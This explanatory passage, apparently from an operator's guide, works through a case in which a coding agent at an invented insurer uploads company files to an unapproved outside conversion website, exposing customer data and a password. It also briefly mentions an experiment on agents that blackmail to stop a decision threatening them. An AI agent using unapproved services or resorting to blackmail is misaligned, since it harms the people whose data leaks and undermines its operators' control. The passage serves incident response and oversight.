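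The drop in blackmail came from changing the agent's surroundings, with no new training, so an operator who rents a model could try the same thing. But blackmail is very different from using an unapproved file converter, and most models have probably had much more training against blackmail than against using a convenient website. The channel in the experiment also promised to halt the decision that threatened the agent, while an agent that requests a tool for a routine task gets only a delay. Operators could test whether a request channel helps in these cases by giving agents tasks that require a tool they don't have, with and without a way to request it, and varying the wait from a minute to a day.

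### A coding agent and an outside file converter

Anthropic has described a real case in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated check stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do next. In the following example, which uses an invented company and invented numbers, nothing stops the agent in time.

An insurer uses a coding agent to move old documents into a new system. The new system cannot read the documents' format and the agent has no converter, so it finds a free conversion website and uploads 120 files. That afternoon, a network monitor flags the traffic.

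**Containment.** The operator pauses the agent, blocks the website for all the company's agents, and saves the logs where the agent cannot change them. The operator does not ask the agent to clean up, because it might delete the files that show what it sent. The operator searches other agents' logs and finds three more runs in the past month that sent another 40 files to the same website. This search is quick because each agent has its own identity; if they had shared one account, the operator would have had to work out which run sent what.

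To find out what data was exposed, a security specialist compares the upload records with the 160 original files. Of these, 150 are blank forms and templates, nine contain customers' names and policy numbers, and one is a configuration file with a working database password. The specialist changes the password at once. The website's operator promises to delete uploads after 24 hours, but the insurer cannot verify this, so it asks the operator for written confirmation. The insurer's data protection officer decides whether to notify the nine customers and the regulator.

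Once the leak is under control, the operator can address the missing converter. The study of 27 unapproved tools suggests asking how broad the need is, how important the task is and what flaws the tool has.

| Question | What the operator finds |
|---|---|
| How often did agents need a converter last month? | In 60 tasks across five teams |
| What did the agents do? | Requested one and stopped in 56 tasks, used the website in 4 |
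| How long did requests wait? | Two working days on average |
| Is the need permanent? | 45 of the 60 tasks belong to one project that ends in two months |
| How important is the task? | The project cannot finish without it |
| How good is the website? | It lost tables in 6 of the 160 files, and the insurer has no contract with its owner |

The 56 requests are the most useful finding. Most agents used the official route, but the security team treated each request as a separate small matter that could wait. If the team had grouped identical requests, it would have noticed the gap in the first week. The requests came from copies of the same model, so the team should not count them as 56 independent opinions, but 60 tasks did need a conversion.

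Only blocking the website would leave employees to convert the files by hand. At 15 minutes per task, that took 15 hours last month and would still take almost four hours a month after the project ends. Approving the website would save that time, but customer data would keep going to a company with no obligations to the insurer. Organizations in the study of 27 tools usually replaced a tool like this one, though that does not prove that replacement works best.

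The insurer installs a converter on its own servers. Installation takes an engineer eight hours and maintenance takes about an hour a month, but the converter saves at least that much time in the first month. The new instructions name the converter and forbid using outside services for company files. The engineer also converts the 160 files again because some had lost their tables.

The four runs that used the website remain recorded as violations, and the 56 that stopped and asked are recorded as correct. The operator announces the converter as the response to those requests. The security team changes its procedure so that five requests for the same missing tool trigger a review within a day.

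A month later, the operator checks the logs. Of 50 tasks that needed a conversion, agents used the new converter for 47 and made requests for the other three, because it could not read the files' format. No agent had tried an outside website. If some had done so with files the approved converter could handle, the missing tool would not have fully explained the unapproved use. The operator would then have to look for a fault in the instructions or report the behavior to the model's developer.
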